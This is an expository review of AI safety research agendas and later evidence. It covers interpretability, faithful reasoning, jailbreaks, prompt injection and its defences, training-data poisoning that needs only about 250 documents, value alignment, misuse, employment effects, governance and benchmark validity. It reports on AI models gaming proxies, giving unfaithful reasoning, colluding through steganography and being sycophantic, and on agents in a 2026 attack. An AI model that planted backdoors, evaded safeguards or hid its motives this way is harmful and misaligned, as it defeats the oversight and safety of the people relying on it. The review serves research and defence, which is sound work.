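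Anwar and colleagues ask "How can we discover (computational) abstractions already present within a neural network?" The question is still open, partly because it isn't clear what would count as success. They favour testing whether an explanation lets someone predict how the model will respond to a change in its input or its internal activity. Several popular methods later failed basic tests of usefulness, and some were no better than random guessing. Using a method to train the model may also teach it to produce a reassuring reading while the behaviour behind it continues, which is another case of gaming a proxy.

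#### Written reasoning

LLMs can also explain their answers by writing out their reasoning first. Anyone can read this reasoning, but it is useful for oversight only if it is faithful, meaning that it reflects what led to the answer. Miles Turpin, a major contributor to the 2024 paper, and others had found that models sometimes gave plausible reasons for an answer without mentioning what had influenced it. In other experiments, editing a model's reasoning sometimes did not change its answer.

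Working step by step often improves a model's answers, perhaps because the extra text allows more computation, even if it doesn't fully record that computation. RLHF might teach a model to write reasoning that evaluators like. Anwar and colleagues ask whether supervising each step makes the reasoning more or less faithful. Rewarding correct steps could encourage a model to rely on them, but it could also teach the model to leave out steps that evaluators would reject.

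Even an honest explanation can be too long for a supervisor to read. If the full reasoning behind a decision takes 50,000 words and the supervisor has time for 1,000, a summary may leave out the important part. Anwar and colleagues suggest letting the supervisor ask for more detail about particular steps. A model can also give its reasoning as a computer program, which specifies each step from question to answer. This works well for a calculation, but someone still has to turn an open-ended question into a precise one, and that can introduce the same ambiguities.

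After the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, investigators worked out the agents' motives partly by reading the agents' written reasoning. But this case doesn't show how often written reasoning reveals misconduct, because investigators would have had much less to find if an agent's reasoning had left out its motives. Whether written reasoning is faithful enough for routine oversight is still an open question.

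### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets around restrictions set by a model's developer. In *direct prompt injection*, a user gets around restrictions set by a company that has built a product on the model. In *indirect prompt injection*, the attacker is a third party who places text in something the model reads, such as a web page. Anwar and colleagues report that attackers had bypassed the safeguards of leading models in many ways.

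Studies were hard to compare because each team defined a successful attack differently. Some looked only at how a reply began, some used a classifier and some read the replies. A reply that began by agreeing but went on to give useless advice might count as a success in one paper and a failure in another. Researchers also lacked strong automatic attacks, so their tests gave only weak evidence that a defence worked. Attack methods that work well on images rely on tiny changes, which are not possible with words, so the versions for text were slower and less reliable.

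Anwar and colleagues ask whether robustness to one type of attack carries over to others. O'Brien and colleagues provide some evidence that it only partly does. They tried two kinds of prompt-based attack on models protected by filtering or by circuit breaking. Both defences helped, but on average filtering worked better against one kind of attack and circuit breaking against the other. Combining them gave broader protection. The experiment covered only questions about biology, and the models had not been finetuned as chatbots.

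Developers can also add protection around the model. One defence rejects text with high *perplexity*, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here n is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to token i. The perplexity is 20 if every token had a probability of 1/20, and 5,000 if every token had a probability of 1/5,000. Ordinary requests rarely have a perplexity that high, so a filter with a high threshold raises few false alarms. Other defences paraphrase the prompt before the model receives it or check the answer before the user sees it. A determined attacker may still adapt to any of these defences.

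Prompt injection is a more fundamental problem. A visitor to an ordinary website can't change the administrator's settings. An LLM, however, receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and outside text as a single sequence of tokens, and nothing in its design guarantees that the developer's instructions will take priority. Developers can label each part and train the model to respect the labels, but in 2024 it was unclear whether that would work reliably in new situations.

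The programmer Simon Willison proposed dividing the work between two models. A planner takes instructions from the user but never reads outside text, and a quarantined model reads outside text but cannot act. Suppose a user asks the system to send a colleague a summary of a web page. The quarantined model writes the summary and stores it under a name, and the planner sends the colleague whatever is stored under that name. An instruction hidden in the page can spoil the summary but cannot change who receives it. However, the planner can't adapt its plan to the page's contents, which many useful tasks require. Anwar and colleagues did not know how effective the design would be or how much it would reduce performance.

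They expect security to be a continuing process in which better attacks lead to better defences. Their question of whether developers can build a secure system around an insecure model therefore remains open, and a single successful defence is unlikely to settle it.

### Poisoned training data

An attacker can also add text to a model's training data. This *poisoning* can plant a backdoor, which the 2021 paper treated as a monitoring problem. Anwar and colleagues ask how a model's size affects its vulnerability to poisoning, because the early evidence conflicted. In one study of finetuning, larger models were more vulnerable to narrow backdoors but less vulnerable to general ones. In a study of RLHF, models with 7 and 13 billion parameters were about equally vulnerable. Pretraining was harder to study because training even the smallest Llama 2 model once would have cost around $300,000.

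Larger models also train on more text. Researchers had usually assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed share of that text, which would make larger models safer because the same share would mean many more documents. The extra text gives no protection if the attacker only needs a fixed number of documents.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tried to decide between these possibilities in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. Javier Rando had been a major contributor to the 2024 paper, and Nicholas Carlini of the 2021 paper was a senior adviser. The team pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. A typical model received about 20 tokens per parameter, or 12 billion for the smallest size and 260 billion for the largest. The team added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data and trained each combination three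 times. The backdoor made a model produce nonsense after a trigger phrase, and the team counted a rise in perplexity of more than 50 as a success.

The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. The 250 documents were 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker controlled 0.1% of the data. At the documents' average length of 1,680 tokens, that would be about 7,000 documents for the smallest model and 155,000 for the largest.

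"Near-constant" is a slightly stronger description than these totals support. They show that the number needed at each size was between 100 and 250, so it could have risen by a factor of up to 2.5 while the training data grew by a factor of about 22. If the number needed grows in proportion to Dᵅ, where D is the amount of data, then

α < ln 2.5 / ln 22 ≈ 0.3

The older assumption implies that α is 1, which the experiment clearly rules out. Souly and colleagues also found that the backdoor took hold at similar points in training across the different sizes, which makes a large hidden rise less likely.

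They got similar results in experiments that took less compute. In one, they resumed the training of a half-trained model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. This partly answers another of Anwar and colleagues' questions, whether continued training can replace full pretraining in such research. In another, they finetuned a model with a backdoor that disabled its refusals. The number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data, even when the harmless examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000.

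The main question is only partly answered. Leading companies' models are likely to be much larger than 13 billion parameters, and more complicated behaviour might take more documents to plant. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the pretraining backdoors would survive realistic safety finetuning, though further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. Anwar and colleagues cite experiments in which standard safety finetuning did little to remove most backdoors, but those backdoors had not been planted during pretraining.

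The result also means that a filter against poisoning has much less room for error than the filter in *Deep Ignorance*, which could miss some biology documents and still keep the model from learning the subject. If a filter removed 99% of 25,000 poisoned documents, 250 would remain. Defenders do have the advantage of acting after the attacker has chosen the documents, so they can inspect both the data and the finished model. Anwar and colleagues also suggest that developers plant harmless poison of their own to see whether it takes effect, but they knew of no method that could reliably detect and remove every backdoor.

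The question about size is easy to test by experiment because the competing answers imply very different numbers. Souly and colleagues planted the backdoors themselves, so they knew what each model should have learned. They could also change the number of documents while keeping the rest of the training the same, and they had a simple measure of success.

A researcher looking for abstractions has none of these advantages. Nobody knows in advance which abstractions a network contains, and more than one may fit its behaviour. Suppose a network sorts whole numbers into odd and even. One researcher thinks it uses the last digit, and another thinks it calculates the remainder after dividing by two. Both explanations predict every answer. The researchers could try to find out which is right by changing the network's internal activity, but they would first have to agree on which activity represents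 a digit or a remainder.

Researchers could make the problem more like the poisoning study by training a network to use a known abstraction and then checking whether a method finds it. Anwar and colleagues list training a network this way as a separate question. Failing this test would make a method hard to trust, but a method that passed might still miss the abstractions a network develops by itself, which could be much harder to recognise than those a researcher trained it to use.

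## The 2024 paper: values, misuse, economic effects and governance

A language model might put many people out of work or follow values that most of its users reject. Anwar and colleagues call such problems sociotechnical and devote five of their 18 challenges to them. They argue that these problems would remain even if researchers solved all the technical ones, and that progress depends mainly on expertise from outside AI, in fields such as law, economics and philosophy.

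The 2024 paper counts these as safety problems because it defines a system as safe to the extent that it is unlikely to contribute to unplanned, undesirable harms. This depends on how people use the system as well as on its technical properties. A model can contribute to a wave of job losses, for example, without anyone intending it. But the definition sets no standard for what counts as harm, so people could disagree about whether a worker who loses a job and soon finds a better one has been harmed.

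The definition fits misuse badly. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out intentional harm, yet one of the five challenges is malicious use, and they say they focus mainly on intentional cases. The definition can still cover a fraud committed with a chatbot if "unplanned" means unplanned by the chatbot's developer. It cannot cover a government that builds a model for censorship, a danger they also discuss, because the developer then plans the harm.

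### Whose values to encode

Developers often say that a model should be helpful, harmless and honest. Anwar and colleagues object that these words mean different things to different people, and that little work explains why developers should choose them over alternatives such as human rights or cooperativeness.

Even one person's values can be hard to identify. Suppose a smoker who has said she wants to quit asks an assistant to order cigarettes. Her instruction and past purchases favour placing the order, but her stated preference is against it. RLHF relies mainly on revealed preferences, the choices people make between options. Anwar and colleagues suspect that developers use revealed preferences largely because they are convenient for the algorithms and have worked well in practice.

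The 2023 paper had already argued that one reward function cannot represent a diverse society. For ways to settle conflicts, the 2024 paper looks to social choice theory, which studies how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision. The theory also shows how difficult this can be. Suppose three equally large groups rank the three values differently:

| Group | First | Second | Third |
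|---|---|---|---|
| A | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Honesty |
| B | Harmlessness | Honesty | Helpfulness |
| C | Honesty | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |

Two out of three groups rank helpfulness above harmlessness, two rank harmlessness above honesty, and two rank honesty above helpfulness. No ranking satisfies all three majorities, so whoever designs the voting procedure helps decide the result.

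If developers ignore such conflicts, they may impose their own values on everyone else. Anwar and colleagues cite a study in which LLMs' answers to psychological tasks most resembled those of people in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. Consulting more people could help, but a company can consult them for appearances and ignore the results.

### How technical ease can decide

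Anwar and colleagues think developers may encode the values that are easy to encode instead of the ones they most want. They compare this to the "hardware lottery", in which a research idea succeeds because it suits the available computers, even if other ideas are better. Their main example is honesty. Developers name it as a goal, but in practice they generally concentrate on helpfulness and harmlessness because honesty costs more to evaluate.

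Suppose an evaluator needs ten seconds to judge whether a reply is rude and ten minutes to check whether it is true. A hundred hours of work on each produces 36,000 judgments about rudeness but only 600 about truth. The reward model will probably learn much more about rudeness than about truth, even if the developer cares equally about both.

Commercial pressure could have a similar effect. Methods that make money quickly help a company hire more people and buy more computing power, so those methods may spread, along with whatever values they encode best. Anwar and colleagues offer this as a possibility and ask how to measure it. The effect might not be permanent, because better measurement could make a neglected value easier to encode. Researchers could also look for a measurable substitute for a value that is hard to encode, but the model might then learn to score well on the substitute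 without following the value itself.

### Doubts about "value alignment"

Anwar and colleagues also question whether "value alignment" is the right name for the goal. Philosophers still disagree about what values are, whether any are universal and how they relate to particular actions. The phrase may suggest that engineers can solve a problem that partly requires political or social remedies.

Anwar and colleagues' strongest objection is about power. If a government used a model to decide welfare claims, claimants might object that they could not appeal its decisions or remove the people who run it, even if the decisions matched the public's values perfectly. Improving the model's values would not fully answer this complaint, because it is about who has authority over whom. The philosophical objection is weaker, since people often cooperate on practical rules without agreeing on what values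 are. Anwar and colleagues do not propose a replacement for the phrase, but they ask researchers to look for alternative or complementary ways to frame the problem.

### Misuse

The 2024 paper covers misinformation, cyberattacks, surveillance, autonomous weapons, and biological and chemical hazards, as well as careless uses in fields such as health. In many of these cases, investigators may be unable to tell which model or user produced a text. Developers can add a watermark, a hidden pattern that identifies a model's output, but someone who downloads an open model may be able to remove the watermark.

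Some remedies also create new problems. Anwar and colleagues suggest that steganography, which can hide a message in a model's ordinary-looking output, could help people evade censorship. When they discuss groups of agents, they describe the same technique as a danger because agents could use it to collude.

Research on biological misuse was inconclusive in 2024. Two studies had found that LLMs could help people with little background make progress towards developing dangerous pathogens, but two others had found them no more helpful than internet search. The samples were small. Anwar and colleagues suggested moving such studies into real laboratories.

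Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, report a randomised trial of this kind. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave 77 access to leading models without safety classifiers. The other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

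Four people with LLMs (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. This is weak evidence that LLMs made no difference, because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues calculated that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other results favoured the LLM group. It had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, including cell culture (68.8%, compared with 55.3% for the internet group), and did better at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. After the trial, the researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that LLMs multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4. The 95% credible interval, 0.74 to 2.62, includes both a modest reduction and a large increase. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM.

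The trial is reasonable evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not transform what novices could do in a laboratory. It did not test trained biologists or later models, and Hong and colleagues warn against using it to estimate the worst case. Two funders, including the industry-backed Frontier Model Forum, each had a representative on the advisory board, but neither had authority over the design.

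### Untrustworthy systems

A system can also harm its users by accident, which fits the paper's definition of safety much better. One US lawyer filed a brief citing a court case that ChatGPT had invented. Biases that finetuning seems to have removed can reappear in unfamiliar tasks, such as writing reference letters or screening job applications. An assistant that deals with several people may share one person's private information when a human would not.

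More accurate models won't necessarily solve the problem, because users may check them less. Suppose a model is wrong 10% of the time and a careful user catches nine out of ten errors. She then accepts a wrong answer 1% of the time. If a new model is wrong 2% of the time and she stops checking, she accepts a wrong answer 2% of the time. Warnings may help at first, but users get used to them. Anwar and colleagues therefore suggest studying whether people get better at judging a model's reliability as they use it, and whether a clearer interface would help.

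### Economic disruption

Anwar and colleagues describe several ways LLMs could reduce workers' incomes. Faster job losses would make it harder for people to retrain and find new work. Workers could also receive a smaller share of a growing economy. For example, if total income rises from 100 to 120 but workers' share falls from 60% to 45%, their income drops from 60 to 54. In the extreme case, machines could do almost any job, and wages would fall to the cost of using a machine instead.

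Skilled workers can refuse to build things they consider wrong, as when technology workers protested against Project Maven, a US military AI project. Anwar and colleagues worry that automation could also affect safety more directly, by making employers less dependent on such workers and so weakening this check.

Some of the best-known evidence on employment comes from Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, who studied payroll records from the company ADP. Their main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks an LLM could affect. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three.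 Employment in the exposed jobs is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace:

1 − 0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.19

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no comparable employment gap among experienced workers and no sign of widespread job losses. The gap came mainly from reduced hiring and was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to assist with them. This pattern is consistent with AI replacing beginners' work, but the researchers say it does not establish the cause. Some of the trends began before ChatGPT, and the gap shrinks when they account for the education each occupation requires. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), they add that the gap is smaller in national surveys than in the ADP data.

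Remote work is a rival explanation, since many of the jobs exposed to AI are also easy to do from home. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) examined 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the US, UK, Canada and Australia. When they considered AI and remote work separately, each predicted a fall of about five percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When they included both, the effect of remote work remained, while the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often statistically indistinguishable from zero. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Lambert and Schindler's remote work data in some of their checks and found that the gap persisted.

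Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work not AI may be hurting young* (2026) describes further evidence for the remote-work explanation. The economist Joshua Mask found that new workers earned less in occupations exposed to remote work, but found no consistent negative effect from exposure to AI.

The European evidence is also mixed. According to Infobae's *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada* (2026), Germany's ifo Institute found that full-time employment of people aged 20 to 24 in highly exposed jobs had fallen by 14% since the third quarter of 2022. The EU agency Eurofound studied all 27 member states and found no confirmation that AI was hurting young people disproportionately. Between 2022 and 2025, the hiring rate for young people fell from 17.9% to 15.9%, while the rate for people aged 30 to 49 fell from 10.2% to 8.9%, a slightly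 larger relative drop. There is therefore stronger evidence that some young workers are struggling than that AI is responsible.

### Governance

Anwar and colleagues list 35 questions about governance on the project's website, more than for any other challenge. The journal version has 34 because it dropped a question about how control over computing power could help independent researchers. The table sorts the website's list by what answering each question mainly requires. The boundaries are rough because many entries combine several questions.

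| What the question mainly needs | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment or technical work | 6 | Can outsiders verify which data a developer used? Would limits on computing power still work if developers spread training across many places? |
| Law, economics or other social research | 25 | Which existing laws apply to LLMs? Would strict rules drive developers to other countries? What are the merits of licensing? |
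| A political choice | 4 | Should governments try to moderate the pace of AI progress? Who should own what a model produces? |

The technical group is small, but many legal proposals depend on it. A ban on training models with certain biological data would be hard to enforce if nobody could check what data a developer had used. Laws can require developers to give regulators documents about training, but regulators still need a way to test whether the documents are accurate.

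Controls on computing power are attractive because large training runs need a lot of specialised hardware, which could make compliance easier to verify. Researchers could test how easily a developer might disguise a large training run or divide it among ordinary computers. Economists could study whether changes in the hardware industry would weaken the controls. Neither study would settle how much power a government should have over private research.

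The question about pace is similar. Supporters of a pause argue that it would give researchers time to develop safety methods. Critics reply that a pause would be hard to enforce and that researchers might tailor their methods too closely to the models available during it. Evidence could make these predictions more accurate, but people who accept the same predictions could still disagree about how much benefit to give up for a lower risk. The other two questions classed as political are how policy should adapt to the speed of progress and how to give affected groups a fair say.

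### The case for and against breadth

The five sociotechnical challenges account for 83 of the website's 213 questions. Anwar and colleagues defend this breadth by arguing that too narrow a technical focus can lead researchers to irrelevant or even harmful solutions. For each challenge they list relevant fields, from anthropology to international relations. Recent evidence supports their case for involving other disciplines. Language model benchmarks could not have produced the results of the laboratory trial, which borrowed its design from medicine, or of the employment studies, which used the methods of labour economics.

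But breadth makes the list harder to act on. A researcher can test how many poisoned documents it takes to plant a backdoor, but it is much less clear what would count as an answer when Anwar and colleagues ask how countries could govern LLMs in a unified way. They wanted their questions to be roughly the size of a thesis, but this one could occupy a whole research institute. They also give no ranking to help a funder choose between it and a question about watermarks.

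The 2021 paper avoided much of this difficulty by leaving out AI policy, but this also excluded problems that technical work alone cannot solve. The 2024 paper could have kept its wider scope and been easier to use if it had marked which questions were ready for an experiment, which needed a lawyer or an economist, and which voters and governments should decide.

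## Whether the papers shaped later research

All three groups hoped to change what other people worked on. Citations are the weakest of four kinds of evidence that could show they succeeded, because a researcher may cite a survey to justify a study they had already planned. Other people's use of a paper's categories is better evidence, and a funder or course naming the paper is better still. The best evidence is a project whose authors say they took their question from the paper.

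Citation counts also need a baseline. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The state of global AI safety research* estimates that the average AI safety article has 33 citations, compared with 16 for AI articles overall. Surveys are also convenient to cite, whether or not they influenced the citing work. A high count for any of the three papers would therefore be little evidence of influence unless someone read the sentences that cite it.

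The 2021 paper's categories have had some further use, partly by Hendrycks, who devised them. The Effective Altruism Forum post he co-wrote keeps alignment and robustness as headings and refers readers to the 2021 paper for specific project ideas, but an author's reference to his own work doesn't show that anyone else took it up. Outsiders have divided the field differently. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a count of papers accepted at three leading machine learning conferences, sorts safety research into 17 topics. These include adversarial robustness and monitoring, but alignment is spread over several topics and systemic safety has no category.

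Two experiments that address questions from the 2024 paper come closest to the best kind of evidence that it shaped later research: the *Deep Ignorance* study of filtered training data and the study of how many poisoned documents it takes to plant a backdoor. But both studies share authors with the survey. The survey may have given those researchers the idea, or they may have included questions they already planned to study.

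### The National Science Foundation's call

The clearest sign of the influence of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) outside its authors' own work is in the US National Science Foundation's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, a call for research proposals posted on 27 February 2023. The call's opening very closely resembles the paper's abstract, and other parts overlap with the paper's contents. The foundation ran the programme with two philanthropic partners, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures.

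| 2021 paper | NSF call |
|---|---|
| Systems are "rapidly increasing in size", acquiring new capabilities and entering high-stakes settings | Systems "rapidly increase in size", acquire new capabilities and enter high-stakes settings |
| Robustness to rare and extreme events | Robustness to extreme events and "tail-risks" |
| Monitoring for anomalies | Monitoring for anomalous and unsafe behaviour |
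| Calibrated confidence, including on unfamiliar data | Unjustified confidence on unfamiliar data, listed as a "silent" failure |
| "Competent errors" | Competently achieving unintended objectives, also listed as a silent failure |
| Robustness to adversaries | Excluded |
| Machine learning for cyber defence and better decisions | Not among the programme's aims |

The first row is the strongest evidence, because the same three observations appear in the paper and the call in the same order and almost the same words, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. The call's synopsis and programme description do not mention the paper, so it is uncertain how the wording reached the call. Whoever drafted the call may have worked from the abstract, or the wording may have come through people involved in both projects. Open Philanthropy had funded a fellowship for Hendrycks.

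The call also differs from the 2021 paper in putting much more emphasis on guarantees. It is for systems whose developers can explain in plain language why the systems are safe, and can support the explanation with rigorous evidence that the system meets a precise specification. The call also covers work on interpreting the internal logic of learned models, whereas Hendrycks had said that he and his co-authors avoided a broad call for interpretability and chose narrower problems, such as honesty and the detection of unexpected abilities.

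The National Science Foundation (NSF) planned to spend $20 million on the programme over two years, with about nine awards a year. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant towards it. The NSF later announced a round of awards in *NSF invests $10.9M in the development of safe artificial intelligence technologies*. According to ExecutiveGov, the money went to 11 projects, or about $1 million each. One was a reinforcement learning framework guided by formal specifications and perception. Another was to develop foundations for safe systems using distributional reinforcement learning, in which a system learns the whole range of possible rewards as well as the average.

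These projects are closer to robotics and control engineering than to most of the 2021 list. The paper probably affected how the NSF described the problem, but it is harder to show that it changed what the grant holders studied. They may have been working on such methods already and found a programme that suited them. A June 2025 workshop report, *Science of Safe AI*, still explains the programme's purpose in nearly the same terms as the NSF did, with "unexpected situations" in place of extreme events.

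### Safety research at the main conferences

Hendrycks wanted more than a third of the machine learning research community to work on safety. The conference count, which covers ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, gives a rough idea of how far the field has moved toward that goal. The 2026 figures leave out NeurIPS, which has not taken place yet.

| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
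| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

A language model decided which papers were about safety from their titles and abstracts, so the totals are estimates. They also depend on how the project defined safety. It counted fairness, truthfulness and reliability separately from safety, so the totals may leave out some work that the 2021 paper asked for, such as better calibration.

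The share in 2026 is about a quarter of what Hendrycks hoped for, if papers are a fair measure of people. This is still a large increase, but the timing suggests that the 2021 paper caused little of it. The share rose by only 0.3 percentage points in the year after the paper came out. It rose fastest between 2023 and 2024, after ChatGPT had given researchers a system to study and a reason to worry about it. The 2023 paper came out during this rise and may have owed its readership to it.

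The topics researchers chose also suggest that the surveys did not lead the field. Adversarial robustness was the largest safety topic from 2020 to 2022. Interpretability overtook it in 2023 and now has 657 papers, more than any other topic. The 2021 paper contains no broad call for interpretability work, a deliberate omission, and the 2024 paper, which has 17 questions about interpretability, came out after it had become the largest topic.

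Most of the growth in safety papers has clearly come from researchers outside the safety organisations and funders that the project tracks, which matches Hendrycks's strategy of recruiting people from outside the existing safety community. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to one of these organisations or funders. In 2026, only 150 of the 954 papers the project could check had one, or about 16%, though the project misses some links. Hendrycks also wanted to reward safety work with prestige, and such rewards now exist. For example, the Berkman Klein Center's biography of Stephen Casper, joint lead author of the 2023 paper, lists a best paper award from an ML Safety Workshop. Neither development shows that researchers had read the 2021 paper.

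### Later surveys and international reports

The influence of the two large papers is easier to trace through the people who wrote them. Stephen Casper co-wrote at least four later surveys of open problems, according to his entry in DBLP, a database of computer science publications, and the author list of *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025). The table lists the three with the clearest overlap.

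| Subject | Authors | Also on the 2021 paper | Also on the 2023 paper | Also on the 2024 paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine unlearning (2025) | 19 | None | Casper, Krueger | Casper, Hernández-Orallo, Krueger, Torr |
| Technical AI governance (2025) | 33 | None | Casper | Anderljung, Bengio, Casper, Chan, Hammond |
| Managing the risks of open-weight models (2026) | 22 | Hendrycks | Casper, Hadfield-Menell | Bengio, Casper |

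Of the three surveys, only the one on open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) shares authors with all of the earlier papers. The fourth survey, on mechanistic interpretability, is by Lee Sharkey, Bilal Chughtai and others, and DBLP dates its journal version to 2025.

Company researchers had a larger part in some of these surveys than in the 2023 and 2024 papers. Joshua Batson of Anthropic co-wrote the interpretability survey. Irene Solaiman and Sasha Luccioni co-wrote the governance survey while at Hugging Face, which is not a frontier developer.

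The later surveys share a format with the 2023 paper. They have similar titles and many authors, and all but the unlearning survey appeared in TMLR, the journal that published the 2023 and 2024 papers. They are narrower than the 2024 paper, which treats governance and interpretability as one challenge each and unlearning as part of another, so they can go into more detail and are easier to update. The shared format looks like the two papers' most visible influence, but it may have spread mainly because Casper and his colleagues kept using it, so it is not evidence that researchers elsewhere found it useful.

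The surveys also share contributors with two international documents. Casper was a writer for the International AI Safety Report, and Yoshua Bengio, an adviser on the 2024 paper, chairs it. Casper was also a lead writer of the Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities that followed a conference in April 2025. The conference's page, SCAI's *Stephen Casper* (2025), describes him as a research resident at the UK's AI safety institute. Governments and their advisers therefore had direct access to someone who knew both large surveys well, and the surveys' ideas probably reached these discussions. But Casper would have drawn on everything he knew, so his involvement does not show which ideas came from the surveys.

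### Overlap with company priorities

Like the surveys, the safety documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2025 and 2026 support testing models for dangerous abilities, using outside evaluators and combining several layers of protection. The companies focus more on containing agents during tests, especially since the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. The surveys focus more on who judges a model's answers, how those judgments become a reward and whose values the model should follow. The 2024 paper also covers effects on employment, which a company's safety tests are poorly suited to measure.

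Common ground between the papers and later research can have explanations other than influence. Scalable oversight, for example, appears in the 2023 and 2024 papers, and Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) observed in *Safetywashing* that it had gained significant traction at Google DeepMind and Anthropic. But the idea was already in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016, and Dario Amodei, who led that paper, now leads Anthropic. The surveys and the company probably got it from the same source. Layered safeguards are older still, and engineers in other industries used them long before anyone applied them to language models.

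Companies and universities also produce much of the research together. Google DeepMind researchers co-wrote 107 of the safety papers in the conference count, but the company led only 42. OpenAI researchers co-wrote 74 and Anthropic researchers 51. Ideas can pass between companies and universities through this work without appearing in a published agenda.

### Long lists and priorities

A researcher with time for one project may get little help from a list of 200 questions. The 2024 paper does not rank its questions. The 2023 paper divides its problems into tractable and fundamental ones, which indicates what kind of solution to expect but not which problem to work on first. The 2021 paper does rate each problem's importance, neglectedness and tractability.

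Such ratings are of limited help in choosing between topics. In the later forum post, Hendrycks and his co-author give all four of their alignment topics the highest mark for both importance and neglectedness, so only tractability varies. Automated research in moral philosophy gets one mark out of three for tractability, while honesty, avoiding unnecessary power and moral decision-making each get two and so have identical scores overall.

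The post also considers how much general progress in AI would help with each problem, and how much work on the problem would speed up general progress. It suggests that more capable models could be better at moral decision-making, that there is little evidence they would be more honest, and that their tendency to seek power would probably get worse. A researcher who accepts these judgments has a reason to skip problems that general progress will fix anyway. On the second question, the post favors honesty over truthfulness as a goal, because making a model more truthful usually includes making it more accurate, which companies already want.

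### Topics that suit publication

The 2021 and 2024 papers both favoured problems that were ready for research, so they may have steered people towards work that is easy to publish. The conference count gives this some support. Of the 2,328 safety papers accepted since 2019, 1,114 (48%) are on interpretability or alignment training, while 45 are on multi-agent safety and 26 are on policy and governance. Nine are on control, which studies how to use a model safely even if it may be working against its developer. Five are on model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to have a fault in order to study it.

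The mismatch is clearest for governance, which accounts for 35 of the 213 questions (16%) on the 2024 paper's website but only about 1% of the conference papers. However, legal scholars do not normally submit work to machine learning conferences, and the count leaves out workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts, where a lot of safety research appears. A subject may therefore have many researchers even if these conferences publish little on it.

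There was also a reason for the surveys to choose publishable problems. Doctoral students need results within a few years, and a topic that no journal or conference will accept is unlikely to attract thousands of academics. The drawback is that the problems left out may be the ones with no clear experiment, no agreed measure of success and no obvious place to publish.

### Whether safety benchmarks measure safety

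The surveys ask for many new benchmarks. Researchers can publish an improved score on a benchmark fairly easily, but the score may have risen only because models have become more capable. Ren and colleagues, in a study with Hendrycks as senior author, call presenting such an improvement as progress on safety "safetywashing".

They began with 12 tests of general ability, including mathematics, medical questions and common sense. They put the scores of 26 chat models in a table B, with a row for each model and a column for each test, and rescaled every column to have the same average and spread. They then found the weighting of the tests, v, along which the models differed most, a method called principal component analysis. Each model's capability score is

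capability of model i = (B · v)ᵢ

This single number captured 70.8% of the variation in the chat models' results. Ren and colleagues then compared the models' order on capability with their order on each safety benchmark, using Spearman's rank correlation. When there are no ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on capability but 2, 1, 3, 5 and 4 on safety. The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8, or 80%.

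On every safety benchmark, a higher score meant safer behaviour, so a negative correlation means that more capable models scored worse on safety. The last column compares safety scores with the computing power used in training, which Ren and colleagues could estimate for 21 of the models.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
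| QuALITY | Understanding long passages | 88.8% | 91.6% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday morality | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| MT-Bench | Conversation that people would prefer | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 77.7% | 77.2% |
| Chatbot Arena | Users' votes between two models | 62.1% | 61.5% |
| Discrim-Eval | Discrimination in decisions | 33.2% | 34.2% |
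| CrowS-Pairs | Stereotypes | 28.5% | 2.8% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Bias when the facts are unclear | −37.3% | −17.5% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Harmful and power-seeking choices in text games | −49.9% | −31.6% |
| Sycophancy | Repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% | −66.8% |

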